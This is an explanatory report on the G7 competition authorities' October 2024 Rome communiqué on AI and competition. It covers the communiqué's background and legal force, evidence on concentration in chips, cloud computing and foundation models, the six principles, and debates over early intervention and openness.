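# The G7 competition authorities' 2024 Rome communiqué on AI and competition

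## Who issued the communiqué and what force it has

The G7 Digital Competition Communiqué is a seven-page joint statement on competition in artificial intelligence (AI). The competition authorities and policymakers of the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and of the European Commission adopted it in Rome on 4 October 2024. They warn that AI markets could become concentrated because few firms control the specialised chips, computing power, data and skilled people that AI developers need. They set out six principles for keeping those markets open and list commitments about their own work, but neither the principles nor the commitments are legally binding.

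### What competition authorities do

A competition authority is a public body that enforces the law against cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers. In a cartel, rivals agree on prices or divide up customers instead of competing for them. Coordination through software is called algorithmic collusion. Abuse of market power usually means foreclosure, which is shutting rivals out by denying them inputs or customers. A firm can do this by tying (making customers take one product to get another) or by self-preferencing (favouring its own product on its own platform).

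Merger control is the power to review, and if necessary block, a deal that gives one firm enough control or influence over another. How much influence is enough varies by country. This matters in AI because large technology companies have often taken minority stakes in AI developers or signed partnerships with them instead of buying them outright.

Except in merger control, competition authorities mostly act after a firm has acted. They gather evidence about a practice, then either decide the case themselves, subject to appeal, or take the firm to court, as the US Justice Department must. Some governments have added ex ante regulation, which binds large firms without an authority first having to prove a violation. The European Union's Digital Markets Act is the best-known example. The United States had no comparable federal law in 2024, and this difference within the G7 explains some of the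 communiqué's careful wording on regulation.

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer has trained on vast amounts of data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The AI stack is the layers that make up an AI service: chips, cloud computing, data, foundation models and applications. For example, a small company that sells a research assistant to lawyers may rent a foundation model from one firm, which runs the model in another firm's data centres, on chips from a third. Any of these layers can become a bottleneck, an input that rivals need and few firms control, and a supplier in one layer may also be a competitor in the next. A contestable market is one where new firms can enter and win customers from incumbents, the firms already strong there. Such a market may have only a handful of sellers, and a market with many sellers may not be contestable if every newcomer depends on the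 same supplier.

### From Paris to Rome

The forum behind the communiqué began in 2019, when France held the G7's rotating presidency. On 5 June, the competition authorities agreed in Paris on a "Common Understanding" about the digital economy, which they shared with the G7 finance ministers in Chantilly in July, as the French authority reported in *G7/ Common Understanding "Competition and the Digital Economy"* (2019). The law firm Freshfields writes in *Tackling the global challenges of digital markets* that the authorities found competition law generally gave them enough tools and flexibility to deal with anticompetitive conduct online.

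By their next meeting, in London in 2021, the authorities increasingly agreed that they needed additional powers and that governments should modernise or strengthen existing approaches, according to Freshfields. They also published a 109-page compendium of what each of them was doing about digital markets. The CMA, the British authority that hosted the meeting, says updates followed in October 2022 under the German presidency and in November 2023 under the Japanese one.

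The Japanese presidency also produced the direct forerunner of the Rome text. At the Tokyo summit on 8 November 2023, the group adopted a "Digital Competition Communiqué" for the first time (Autorité de la concurrence, 2023). Seven of the eighteen paragraphs in the G7's *Digital Competition Communiqué* (2023) concern emerging technologies, chiefly generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Much of the Rome communiqué's analysis already appears in this earlier text. The authorities named data, skilled staff and computing power as key inputs, though they did not yet mention chips. They warned that incumbents could harm rivals through tying or self-preferencing and entrench themselves through acquisitions or partnerships. They also stated that current competition law applies to AI and that new AI-specific laws may complement it. They conceded that they needed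 to discuss generative AI further, and agreed to prepare a summit under Italy's presidency in 2024.

The G7 ministers for industry, technology and digital affairs gave that summit its political mandate when they met in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March 2024. Their *Ministerial Declaration* (2024) called on the competition authorities to follow the AI industry, address competition issues and "prevent adverse effects at an early stage". It backed a summit in Rome with a particular focus on AI, where participants were to exchange views on horizon scanning (looking for early signs of trouble in a market), enforcement and new regulatory approaches.

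Staff of the authorities did the preparatory work through a working group on AI, which they formed in 2024. According to Canada's Competition Bureau (2024), the group examined possible competition problems with generative AI and algorithms and identified several major concerns. Its work led to a nine-page discussion paper on competition in the AI stack.

Accounts of who wrote the discussion paper differ. Germany's Bundeskartellamt, in *G7 competition summit in Rome* (2024), describes it as the joint work of the participating authorities. The Autorité de la concurrence (2024) calls it a summary of the year's discussions between their representatives. The paper itself lists staff of the Italian authority as its authors and carries a disclaimer that it does not represent any authority's views. The paper's own attribution is safer to follow. On that basis, the paper is good evidence of what officials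 had been discussing but a poor basis for attributing a position to, say, the Japanese or American authority, because the whole group agreed only to the communiqué.

The summit took place behind closed doors at the headquarters of the Italian competition authority (AGCM) on the afternoon of 3 October and the morning of 4 October 2024. AGCM's president, Roberto Rustichelli, chaired it, and 35 delegates attended, according to the authority's press release, *G7 Competition*. The agenda followed the ministers' list closely. On the first day, the delegates used the discussion paper to discuss horizon scanning and enforcement. On the second, they discussed policy and regulation with the help of a note from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on how regulation and enforcement work together against the market power of large platforms. No public record exists of who argued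 for what, so outsiders have only the finished text and the participants' own accounts.

### The July 2024 statement and the wider group

Ten weeks earlier, on 23 July 2024, some of the same officials had issued a shorter joint statement on competition and generative AI. The four signatories were the European Commission's competition commissioner, the chief executive of the British authority, the head of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission.

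In *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024) set out three risks: concentrated control of key inputs, with specialised chips now listed first; large digital firms entrenching their market power or extending it into AI; and partnerships and investments that major firms could use to neutralise competitive threats. They offered three principles in response: fair dealing, interoperability (the ability of different firms' products to work together) and choice. They added that algorithms might help competitors fix prices, and that firms might use consumers' data deceptively to train models.

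The Rome communiqué closely resembles what four agencies had already published in July. The Bundeskartellamt's summary of the communiqué lists the same three competition risks in the same order. The communiqué also repeats the July principles and adds market entry, innovation, and transparency and accountability, for a total of six. The Rome summit therefore mostly confirmed the four agencies' diagnosis.

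What changed was the number of authorities behind it. The Competition Bureau lists nine G7 competition authorities:

| Jurisdiction | Authority | In the July 2024 statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Competition Bureau | No |
| European Union | Directorate-General for Competition (DG Competition) of the European Commission | Yes |
| France | Autorité de la concurrence | No |
| Germany | Bundeskartellamt | No |
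| Italy | Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM) | No |
| Japan | Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) | No |
| United Kingdom | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Yes |
| United States | Department of Justice, Antitrust Division | Yes |
| United States | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes |

Geographic coverage grew less than the number of authorities suggests. The European Commission already enforced EU competition law in France, Germany and Italy, so Canada and Japan were the only jurisdictions with no signatory in July.

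A second difference is that government policymakers issued the Rome text together with the competition authorities, according to the FTC. These policymakers are officials from the ministries that write competition law and digital regulation, as the summits' co-hosts illustrate. In Tokyo, the JFTC co-hosted with a unit of Japan's Cabinet Secretariat. In Ottawa in 2025, the co-host was Canada's Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025). For the Paris summit of 4 December 2026, it was a directorate of the French economy ministry, according to the same authority's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The policymakers' involvement matters because only a government can propose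 new law, while an authority can promise to enforce existing law.

### Legal standing

The communiqué creates no legal powers or duties. It is not a treaty, and no court can apply it. A company does not break the law merely by ignoring one of the six principles, and an authority that fails to keep a commitment faces no sanction.

Each authority still acts under its own laws. If a large cloud provider refused computing power to a rival developer of foundation models, the European Commission would have to show that the provider had abused a dominant position under the EU treaties. The Justice Department would have to persuade an American judge that the provider had unlawfully maintained or sought a monopoly under the Sherman Act of 1890. The two could reach opposite results on the same facts, and the communiqué would not oblige either to give way. Vestager and the three other agency heads had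 written in July that their legal powers differ and that their decisions "will always remain sovereign and independent". Doha Mekki, who led the Antitrust Division's delegation in Rome, said in the Justice Department's press release that exchanging experience with foreign enforcers helps the United States better apply its own antitrust laws.

The authorities' differing powers also affect how they can apply the principles. One principle, in the Competition Bureau's paraphrase, is about consumers having clear and correct information. The FTC and the CMA enforce consumer protection law as well as competition law, so they could act directly on a misleading claim about an AI product. DG Competition has no consumer protection mandate, so for it the principle is closer to a statement of aims.

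Lawyers who advised companies on the text in October 2024 interpreted it differently. The law firm Mintz noted in *G7 Competition Authorities, Including DOJ and FTC, Release Joint Statement on AI* (2024) that the communiqué does not detail specific enforcement actions or concrete policies, though it saw evidence of a joint focus. Mondaq's *US DOJ and FTC Join G7 Competition Authorities* took it as a strong sign that the American agencies and their foreign counterparts intended to bring more enforcement actions against AI companies. Both readings can be right, because a non-binding text can still show companies where investigators are looking, and they may adjust a contract or a planned acquisition accordingly. But the officials' intentions may change, and their successors are free to drop them.

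### How the authorities presented it at home

The authorities' press releases give some idea of what each wanted from the text. AGCM emphasized risks to society. It titled its release "Authorities against AI risks" and singled out concerns about human innovation and copyright, consumer protection, privacy and data protection, which go well beyond the usual business of a competition authority. It also quoted the passage in which the group acknowledges that AI-specific regulation may help make AI systems safe and trustworthy.

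The two American agencies, the FTC and the Justice Department, took a narrower position. Both stressed concentrated market power, possible collusion or improper information sharing through AI, and the need for "vigorous and timely" enforcement. Neither mentioned copyright or new regulation, but the Autorité de la concurrence in France, where the Digital Markets Act applies, listed the interplay between ex ante regulation and competition law among the summit's topics.

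Canada's Competition Bureau wrote mostly about the six principles and about developing AI responsibly and ethically. It linked them to the Hiroshima Process, the voluntary guidelines for developers of advanced AI that the G7 agreed on in 2023.

None of these accounts misreports the communiqué, because its text is broad enough for an enforcement agency to present it as a promise of enforcement and for others to present it as a statement on responsible AI. That breadth probably made it easier for nine authorities and their governments to agree, but it also makes it hard to tell from a signature which parts an authority cared about most.

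### The parts of the document

The communiqué has 22 numbered paragraphs:

- Paragraphs 1–3 are the introduction, on the summit and its subject.
- Paragraphs 4–8 contain the diagnosis: the state of AI markets, the risks to competition, and the wider risks to creators, consumers and privacy.
- Paragraph 9 lists the six guiding principles.
- Paragraphs 10–20 cover the role of the authorities and policymakers, with their commitments on enforcement, regulation, technical knowledge, and cooperation between regulators and across borders.
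- Paragraphs 21–22 deal with the next steps, ahead of Canada's G7 presidency in 2025.

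## Why the authorities feared concentration, and how far the evidence supports them

Paragraphs 4–8 of the communiqué are mostly about what could happen. A few large technology companies supply much of what AI developers need while also competing with them, and the authorities feared that these companies could use their position to keep newcomers out. Timing matters to the argument because in search and social media, a few firms had become very hard to dislodge by the time authorities acted. In its June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the OECD likewise warns that acting early may hamper innovation, but that by the time authorities act late, concentration may already be difficult to reverse.

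Market data from 2025 and 2026 support the authorities' concerns well for chips, fairly well for cloud computing, and much less for foundation models, where many developers have entered the market and prices have fallen.

### The authorities' concerns

The authorities' main concern was control of inputs. To train a foundation model, a developer needs thousands of specialised chips working in parallel, usually in a cloud provider's data centre, as well as data, electricity and scarce expert staff. A firm that controls one of these inputs can refuse to supply rivals, supply them late or charge them more. For example, if a cloud provider gives its own researchers the newest chips six months before it rents them to anyone else, outside developers can still train models, but more slowly and at higher cost. The OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Competition in AI infrastructure*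 (2026) reports that the economist Helena Perrone described this mechanism to the OECD's Competition Committee on 4 December 2025, saying that priority access to chips or discounted computing power could affect how fast firms innovate.

Self-preferencing, tying and bundling (selling several products as one package) allow a firm to use a strong product to promote a weaker one. For example, a company whose office software runs on most work computers could add its own AI assistant to the subscription at no visible extra cost. A rival's assistant might be better, but customers would have to pay for it separately. The company could also give rivals poorer access to the documents and calendars an assistant needs. These cases are difficult for authorities because customers often like such packages at first. The harm comes later, if rivals stop competing and the company then raises its price or stops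 improving the product.

An incumbent may also extend its existing power into AI markets without doing any of this, because it already has customers, money and data. In a note for the roundtable, *La Concurrence dans les infrastructures d'intelligence artificielle* (OECD, 2025), the French authorities wrote that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the world's largest search index and, in YouTube, its largest collection of videos. A large user base may bring a further advantage through a data feedback loop, in which the developer learns from people's use of a model and improves it, and the improvement attracts more users. Incumbents also have a defensive motive. An AI assistant that answers questions directly could replace a search engine, so the search engine's owner has good reason to want control of the assistant.

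The authorities are concerned that large firms could use partnerships and hiring to gain influence over a promising rival without triggering merger control. In a typical partnership, a cloud provider invests billions in a developer, which agrees to use the provider's data centres. In November 2024, Amazon invested a further $4 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud business its primary training partner (Jackson and Hogg, 2025, *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, the OECD's background note for the roundtable). An investor that shares in a rival's profits has less reason to compete hard against it, and may learn about the rival's technology and plans. A firm can also hire a start-up's founders and engineers without buying the company, so there may be no acquisition for an authority to review. But partnerships also help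 new developers enter the market, since few could afford to train large models without a rich investor.

Algorithmic collusion and surveillance pricing arise more from how firms use AI than from who makes it. If most landlords in a city send their rents and vacancies to the same software company, and it recommends a rent to each of them, they may all end up charging more without speaking to one another. Pricing programs might also learn by trial and error that undercutting a competitor is unprofitable. In surveillance pricing, a single seller uses personal data, such as location or browsing history, to estimate how much each customer would pay. Both practices could occur even if a hundred firms developed foundation models, so figures on who sells chips or models neither support nor weaken these concerns.

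The authorities also raised concerns about creators, consumers and privacy. Developers train models on books, pictures and journalism, and the resulting systems may compete with the people who produced that work. The authorities added that AI firms may hold monopsony power over creators, meaning that the firms can pay less because they face few competing buyers. For example, a newspaper that can license its archive to only three developers has little bargaining power. This claim is harder to assess than the others because creators may have little bargaining power for a different reason. If developers can lawfully train on a work without a licence, they have little reason to pay for it, however many developers there are. For consumers, the risks include misleading information about AI products and the collection of more personal data than consumers realise. Both can also harm competition,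 since people who do not know what a product does or what data it collects cannot choose well between suppliers.

### Where the discussion paper differs

The discussion paper by AGCM's staff covers much of the same ground but is more cautious on two points. The staff considered the effect of data feedback loops not yet established, and they credited open models with fostering competition. Both points matter to the argument about extending existing power. If feedback loops are weak, an incumbent's millions of users give it less of a lead in AI, and if good open models are available, a newcomer can start from one.

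The communiqué also raises concerns about energy, wage coordination and buyer power over creators. Wage coordination here means employers using algorithms to collude on pay. For example, hospitals that compete for the same nurses could use shared software to hold down the nurses' pay.

Later evidence supports the addition of energy. Jackson and Hogg cite the British authority's finding that energy is a data centre's largest operating cost and that limited access to it can hold back new capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have bought stakes in energy suppliers or signed long-term contracts with them. A smaller cloud company would struggle to do the same.

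### Fixed costs and open-weight models

Open models matter so much to the dispute because they can spare a newcomer the expense of training its own model. Suppose, for illustration, that training a foundation model costs $500 million. A company with 100 million users spends $5 per user on training, while a newcomer with 5 million users spends $100 per user on an equally good model. The newcomer cannot charge $95 more for the same product, so it needs investors who will accept years of losses. If it instead downloads an open-weight model and adapts it for $5 million, it spends only $1 per user, less than the incumbent does.

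The calculation leaves out the cost of running the model each time someone uses it. Suppose the newcomer rents computing power from a cloud provider that also offers its own model, and pays $5 more per user than the provider's own model business does. The newcomer's cost rises to $6 per user, which eliminates its advantage. An open-weight model solves the problem of training costs, but the newcomer still depends on whoever controls the computing power.

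In their note, the French authorities pointed out that published weights make it easier to adapt and run models but are of only marginal use to a firm training a new foundation model, which has to produce its own weights. They put the price of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at €30,000 to €40,000. Five thousand of them would cost €150 million to €200 million, before electricity and staff.

### The opposing view

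Critics of the authorities' diagnosis generally accept that some layers of the AI stack are concentrated, but dispute how long that will last and whether it justifies intervention. In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), the Brussels think tank CERRE wrote that many developers now build specialised services on large open models, "avoiding the huge costs of building an entirely new model". It also expected smaller cloud companies to benefit as demand shifts from large-scale training to fine-tuning (adapting a trained model) and inference (running one), which do not require the largest data centres. CERRE found this promising overall, but accepted that some developers' growing dependence on large foundation models and particular datasets might call for targeted intervention.

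The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research centre that is generally sceptical of new regulation, objects more to the authorities' general approach. In a white paper on AI assistants and agents, ICLE argues that AI could be disruptive enough to require its own analysis, and warns against "mechanical replication of the Big Tech–centric framework" of recent competition policy. On this view, comparing AI with search and social media may be misleading, because AI could finally weaken the incumbents in those markets.

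Business at OECD, which represents companies at the organisation, made a similar case at the OECD roundtable. It said that firms in AI infrastructure compete through research and innovation, and that hasty enforcement could reduce their incentives to invest. It also argued that no single test suits every layer, since new firms can start building data centres much more easily than they can enter the market for advanced chips, according to the French version of the record, the OECD's *Compte rendu de la table ronde sur la concurrence* (2026).

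Officials accept part of this. Jackson and Hogg write that concentration is "not inherently problematic", since high profits may at first be a reward for innovation. They add that, once dominant, a firm may gain more from blocking smaller rivals than from inventing something new. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026) reports that participants also acknowledged that conventional indicators may miss how firms compete in fast-moving markets. Besides the size of market shares, it therefore matters whether they are changing and how easily customers can leave.

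### Chips and memory

Jackson and Hogg collected reported global shares for several parts of the supply chain. They caution that these parts may not match the markets an authority would define in a legal case.

| Segment | Largest suppliers | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography (machines that print circuits onto chips) | ASML | Over 80% |
| Manufacturing of advanced AI chips | TSMC | Over 80% |
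| Graphics processing units (GPUs) for AI | Nvidia | Over 80% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 60% combined |
| Chip design software | Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens | Over 60% combined |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Over 60% combined |

Estimates of Nvidia's market share depend on which chips they include. *Competition in GenAI*, from the German think tank cep, put Nvidia's share of the market for AI GPUs at up to 92% in January 2026. *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, from Voronoi, also included the non-GPU AI chips that some cloud companies design themselves, and measured shipments by computing power. On that basis, Nvidia had 65.5% in the fourth quarter of 2025, Google had about 22%, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei had 5% or less each. The lower figure better describes how far the world's AI computing depends on Nvidia. The higher one is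 closer to what a developer faces when buying chips, because the cloud companies have mostly kept their own designs in their own data centres. Google has recently begun to sell its latest chip to outside customers, which Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a semiconductor expert at the OECD, described at the roundtable as new among the large American cloud providers.

Software makes it harder for developers to leave Nvidia. Those who train models on its chips use CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming environment, and need a different one if they switch to AMD's chips. Japan's delegation told the roundtable that changing chips can require developers to rewrite software extensively. It found stronger competition between chip suppliers in inference, where speed and energy efficiency matter more than sheer computing power. The economist Marc Bourreau considered the chip market highly concentrated but potentially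 contestable, because rival chipmakers, cloud companies and large AI developers are looking for alternatives. But he noted that Nvidia's share had remained fairly stable while the market grew rapidly.

A cloud company can reduce its dependence on Nvidia by designing its own chips, but it still competes with Nvidia for the same factories and memory. Only TSMC and Samsung can currently manufacture the most advanced AI chips at the necessary scale, according to Kleinhans, and all chips used to train AI in the cloud need high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make.

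Memory has become a larger part of the problem since the Rome summit. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that memory accounted for 63% of the component costs of AI chips in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Digital Today. At the roundtable, the OECD's staff said that acute shortages of some types of server memory could both harm and help competition. Shortages raise prices, but they also encourage customers to try other suppliers and make it easier for newcomers to raise money. The benefits to competition will probably be slow to arrive, because a chip factory takes years to build, and demand may have fallen by the time it opens.

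Conventional collusion is also plausible in the memory market. The OECD considers the risk fairly low at the leading edge of AI infrastructure, where technology changes quickly and one firm often has a large lead. The risk is higher in mature parts of the supply chain, where a few similar firms sell similar products. Standard memory chips fit that description, and their makers have formed a cartel before.

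The evidence for the authorities' concern about control of inputs is strongest for chips. Chip design has some competition, especially for inference, but manufacturing and memory have much less.

### Cloud computing

The three largest cloud providers have slowly increased their lead. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in business spending on cloud infrastructure at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), from the trade publication CRN, gives 67% for the second quarter of 2026, citing the same research firm. Other estimates differ (the OECD's policy brief has 74% for 2023), so the trend within one series is more informative than any single number. The three also compete with one another; in the year to mid-2026, Amazon's share fell by two points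 and Google's rose by two.

These figures include ordinary cloud services such as hosting websites and company databases. For AI computing power alone, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates most chip sales because companies do not disclose them, and it warns that the uncertainty is often significant. Ownership is also an imperfect measure of power over customers. Meta, for example, uses its chips for its own services and does not run a cloud business.

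New firms have entered the cloud market. CoreWeave, which specialises in computing for AI, grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in two years and is now among the ten largest cloud providers, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Its revenue is still little more than 1% of the market, and it had help from Nvidia, which invested in it and agreed, until 2032, to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. CoreWeave's success is therefore better evidence that a firm can enter the market with Nvidia's support than that one could do so without it.

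The authorities' case on switching is also fairly strong. Bourreau distinguished technical barriers, such as the complexity of moving a system, from commercial ones, such as fees for transferring data out and free credits for start-ups. The French note describes an extreme case in which some automated tools for building AI models never give customers the finished model, so a customer that changes provider has to rebuild it from scratch. Companies in Japan disagreed about how serious the problem is, and some told Japan's authority that switching remained practical. South Korea's authority studied its own market and did not formally identify any illegal practices.

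The authorities' concern about concentration fits cloud computing less well than chips, because several large cloud providers compete for customers, and domestic firms in countries such as South Korea do well in sectors like finance and public administration. But AI developers that need the largest data centres have few suppliers to choose from, and the biggest of these suppliers also develop AI models.

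### Foundation models

The critics' best evidence on this point comes from the OECD's policy brief, which counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and 453 active models, up from 22. It also tracked which developers offered the best available performance at a given price. The number of developers in that position rose from two to eight over three years, and each typically kept it for only a few months. Both newer AI companies and incumbents lost their places. If data feedback loops gave an early leader a decisive advantage, the lead should have changed hands less often. AGCM's staff were therefore right to be cautious about such loops in 2024.

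Prices have also fallen, with the OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models down nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. This is weaker evidence of competition than the changes in leadership, because better chips and more efficient models would have lowered costs anyway. The drop also does not mean that every customer pays less. Developers usually charge by the token, a small unit of text, and AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. If the price falls by 80% and a task needs ten times as many tokens, the cost of the task doubles.

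Open-weight models have added to the competitive pressure. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that the French note describes as cheap to develop and apparently comparable to the most advanced models of the time. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Many businesses can accept that delay for tasks such as summarising documents or answering routine customer questions, but a cybersecurity company that needs the most capable model may not be able to. The OECD warns that developers could restrict access to their strongest models in ways that favour large incumbents in fields such as cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance.

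The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, because few firms can pay for training at the frontier. Many of the 47 developers also depend on the same chips and cloud providers, so having many developers does little to resolve the concern about inputs. There may be room for more developers. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the leading developers did not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, though it thought OpenAI and Anthropic could rapidly increase their share. It called these estimates tentative.

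### Applications

There is less evidence on applications, partly because the category covers everything from legal research tools to customer service. The OECD concluded in *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (2025) that the effect of AI on competition depends heavily on the sector, the size and abilities of the firms in it, and their access to inputs. Perrone told the roundtable that these markets currently appear competitive, but that this could change if users become tied to one company's products.

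Perrone and Bourreau disagreed somewhat about where power in AI comes from. Perrone argued that it currently comes more from access to chips and computing power than from access to users, unlike in search or social media. Bourreau replied that users still matter to the companies that sell computing power, which offer start-ups cheap cloud access that can lock those start-ups in over time. Perrone answered that she was describing the present, and that access to users could become more important as AI markets develop. If it does, the authorities' concerns about tying, self-preferencing and default settings will matter more, even if chips become easier to obtain.

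## What the principles ask for, and the objections to them

The authorities respond to these risks with the six principles in paragraph 9. Most describe a desirable market without specifying who should do what to bring it about. The commitments in paragraphs 10–20 are somewhat more concrete. Critics object mainly that authorities may intervene too early, that open AI systems can be dangerous, and that competition may make AI less safe.

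### The six principles

The examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the communiqué.

| Principle | What it asks for | What it could mean in practice | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair competition | Incumbents should not shut out rivals | A cloud provider with its own models does not delay rival developers' access to new chips | An aim, though existing competition law already covers much of it |
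| Fair access and opportunity | Newcomers should be able to get the inputs they need | A chip supplier does not turn away a start-up for also buying from a competitor | A goal, with no set prices or terms |
| Choice | Customers should have real alternatives and be able to switch | An office software company lets customers replace its AI assistant with another | A goal, with no test for how much choice is enough |
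| Interoperability | Different firms' systems should work together, and customers should be able to move their data | The same company lets a rival's assistant read a user's calendar, with the user's permission | Mostly a goal, but with a firmer promise to examine companies' objections |
| Innovation | Markets should leave room for new products and ideas | An authority asks whether a deal would remove a promising rival, even one with few sales | A goal |
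| Transparency and accountability | People should have clear and correct information about AI | A developer tells publishers that it trains on their work and lets them refuse | A goal, which consumer and data protection law can partly enforce |

The wording determines how much the authorities have promised. They can "aim to take steps" and fail without breaking their word, and writing that a measure "could help" does not commit them to adopting it. They make a firmer commitment when they write that they "will closely scrutinize" claims that interoperability weakens privacy or security. A company that makes such a claim should expect to need evidence, although an authority could still accept the claim after examining it.

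The principles can also conflict with one another. *Competition guiding principles*, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's analysis of the Rome text, notes that the authorities' suggestions on openness raise questions about privacy and security and could reduce the value of a company's investment. Suppose a developer spends €100 million on licensing and cleaning training data. If a government then makes it share the data with competitors, newcomers gain access, but the next developer has less reason to make a similar investment. The communiqué has no rule for choosing between access and innovation.

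Authorities already had a precedent on transparency. The French authority had found that Google used press publishers' content to train its Gemini model without notifying them or giving them an effective way to opt out. That case rested on French proceedings over publishers' rights, so other G7 authorities may not be able to reach the same result.

### The commitments

*G7 Competition Authorities against AI risks* (2024), from the Italian authority AGCM, summarised the G7 authorities' intentions as understanding AI better, monitoring markets continuously and cooperating more across borders. The full list is longer, and outsiders can check some parts much more easily than others.

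| Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Act before harm becomes "entrenched or irreversible" | When authorities open cases, but rarely why they decided against opening one |
| Design remedies that take account of how markets will change | Published decisions, and whether the remedies still work a few years later |
| Watch partnerships between large firms and AI developers | Formal reviews and published studies, but not informal monitoring |
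| Use regulation alongside enforcement | New laws and decisions to apply existing rules to AI services |
| Support public computing capacity | Budgets, the number of chips and who gets to use them |
| Build technical expertise | Staff numbers and new specialist units, where authorities publish them |
| Cooperate with other regulators and across borders | Meetings and joint publications, but not most exchanges about individual cases |

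Public computing capacity is the easiest to check because the only question is whether a government has paid for the machines. It also depends least on the competition authorities, which do not control those budgets. The United States had already launched a pilot of its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and models. Such a programme helps universities directly, but it would do little for start-ups unless it admitted companies.

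Forward-looking remedies are hard to design. If an authority orders a cloud provider to rent a particular chip to its rivals, the order may be useless within two years, once rivals want a newer chip. The authority could instead require the provider to offer rivals the same chips it gives its own AI researchers, at the same time. That order would stay useful longer, but someone would have to check the provider's internal allocation of chips year after year. Norton Rose Fulbright expected both authorities and companies to weigh such monitoring costs carefully.

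The G7 authorities committed to watching partnerships, but legal limits on reviewing such deals were evident even before the summit. Germany's authority had concluded that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because OpenAI did too little business in Germany. Several EU countries that lacked the power to review Microsoft's hiring of staff from the AI start-up Inflection had asked the European Commission to review it. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled, in the *Illumina/Grail* case, that countries cannot refer deals that they could not review themselves. Some countries, including Italy and Denmark, have "call-in" powers that let them examine deals below the usual size thresholds, but authorities without such powers may be unable to stop a partnership they are watching.

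Norton Rose Fulbright considered the communiqué's warning about firms "acquiring critical talent" new. The warning is hard to apply because hiring a rival's engineers may weaken the rival but also raises engineers' pay. If authorities discouraged such hiring too broadly, they would reduce competition for workers, which the communiqué also aims to protect.

### Acting early or waiting

An authority that acts early has to predict what a market will look like, and it can be wrong. It may stop conduct that would have been harmless or even helpful, which economists call a false positive, or allow conduct that turns out to be harmful, which they call a false negative.

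A false positive might be blocking an investment that a start-up needs to train its next model. The start-up may close, and other investors may become more cautious. A false negative might be allowing an exclusive contract for chips that leaves other developers without enough computing power. Both mistakes are hard to see afterwards, since nobody can observe the products that the blocked investment would have paid for or the companies that would have been founded without the exclusive contract.

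The two sides disagree about whether new rivals would appear soon enough to limit the harm from an exclusive contract, and the answer can change what an authority should do. Suppose an authority thinks there is a 30% chance that a contract will shut out rivals and cost customers $10 billion, and a 70% chance that it will do no harm and save them $3 billion. Banning the contract has an expected cost of $2.1 billion in lost savings, compared with $3 billion for allowing it, so the authority should ban it. But if new rivals would appear within a few years and limit the harm to $4 billion, the expected cost of allowing the contract falls to $1.2 billion, and the authority should allow it.

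Critics of early action stress how quickly markets correct themselves. The classic version of this argument is *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), by the American legal scholar Frank Easterbrook. If a harmful practice is wrongly allowed, he argued, high profits attract new competitors who eventually undo the mistake, whereas a mistaken ban can last for decades because courts follow precedent. AI technology also changes every few months, so an authority may spend three years on a problem that has disappeared by the time it decides.

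The authorities reply that some markets, such as search and social media, do not correct themselves in any reasonable time, so if an authority waits for proof of harm, there may be no rival left to benefit from its decision.

The arguments for acting early and for waiting each hold for part of the AI stack. Leadership in foundation models changes often, so waiting does less harm there. A shortage of manufacturing capacity for chips or memory can last for years, so a contract that locks up the supply deserves earlier attention.

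Authorities also have options between doing nothing and imposing a ban. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to provide information about AI investments and partnerships without accusing any of them of a violation. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, just knowing that an authority is investigating can sometimes persuade a platform to give competitors access. The British authority reviewed Microsoft's hiring from Inflection and cleared it, so an early review does not have to lead to intervention. But a review still takes companies' time and money, and a start-up that needs funding within weeks may not survive a long one.

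### Openness and security

The communiqué suggests that governments might require developers to make some components of their models open. Both this suggestion and the authorities' distrust of security arguments against interoperability have become harder to defend as models have become more capable.

Interoperability usually demands much less of a developer than publishing a model does. A developer can let another company's software send questions to its model while keeping the model on its own servers. If a user starts writing malicious software, the developer can cut that user off. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (the trained parameters), it cannot take them back, and anyone who has downloaded them can remove the safeguards. Even a strong security argument against open weights may therefore give little reason to stop customers from moving their data or connecting a rival's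 product.

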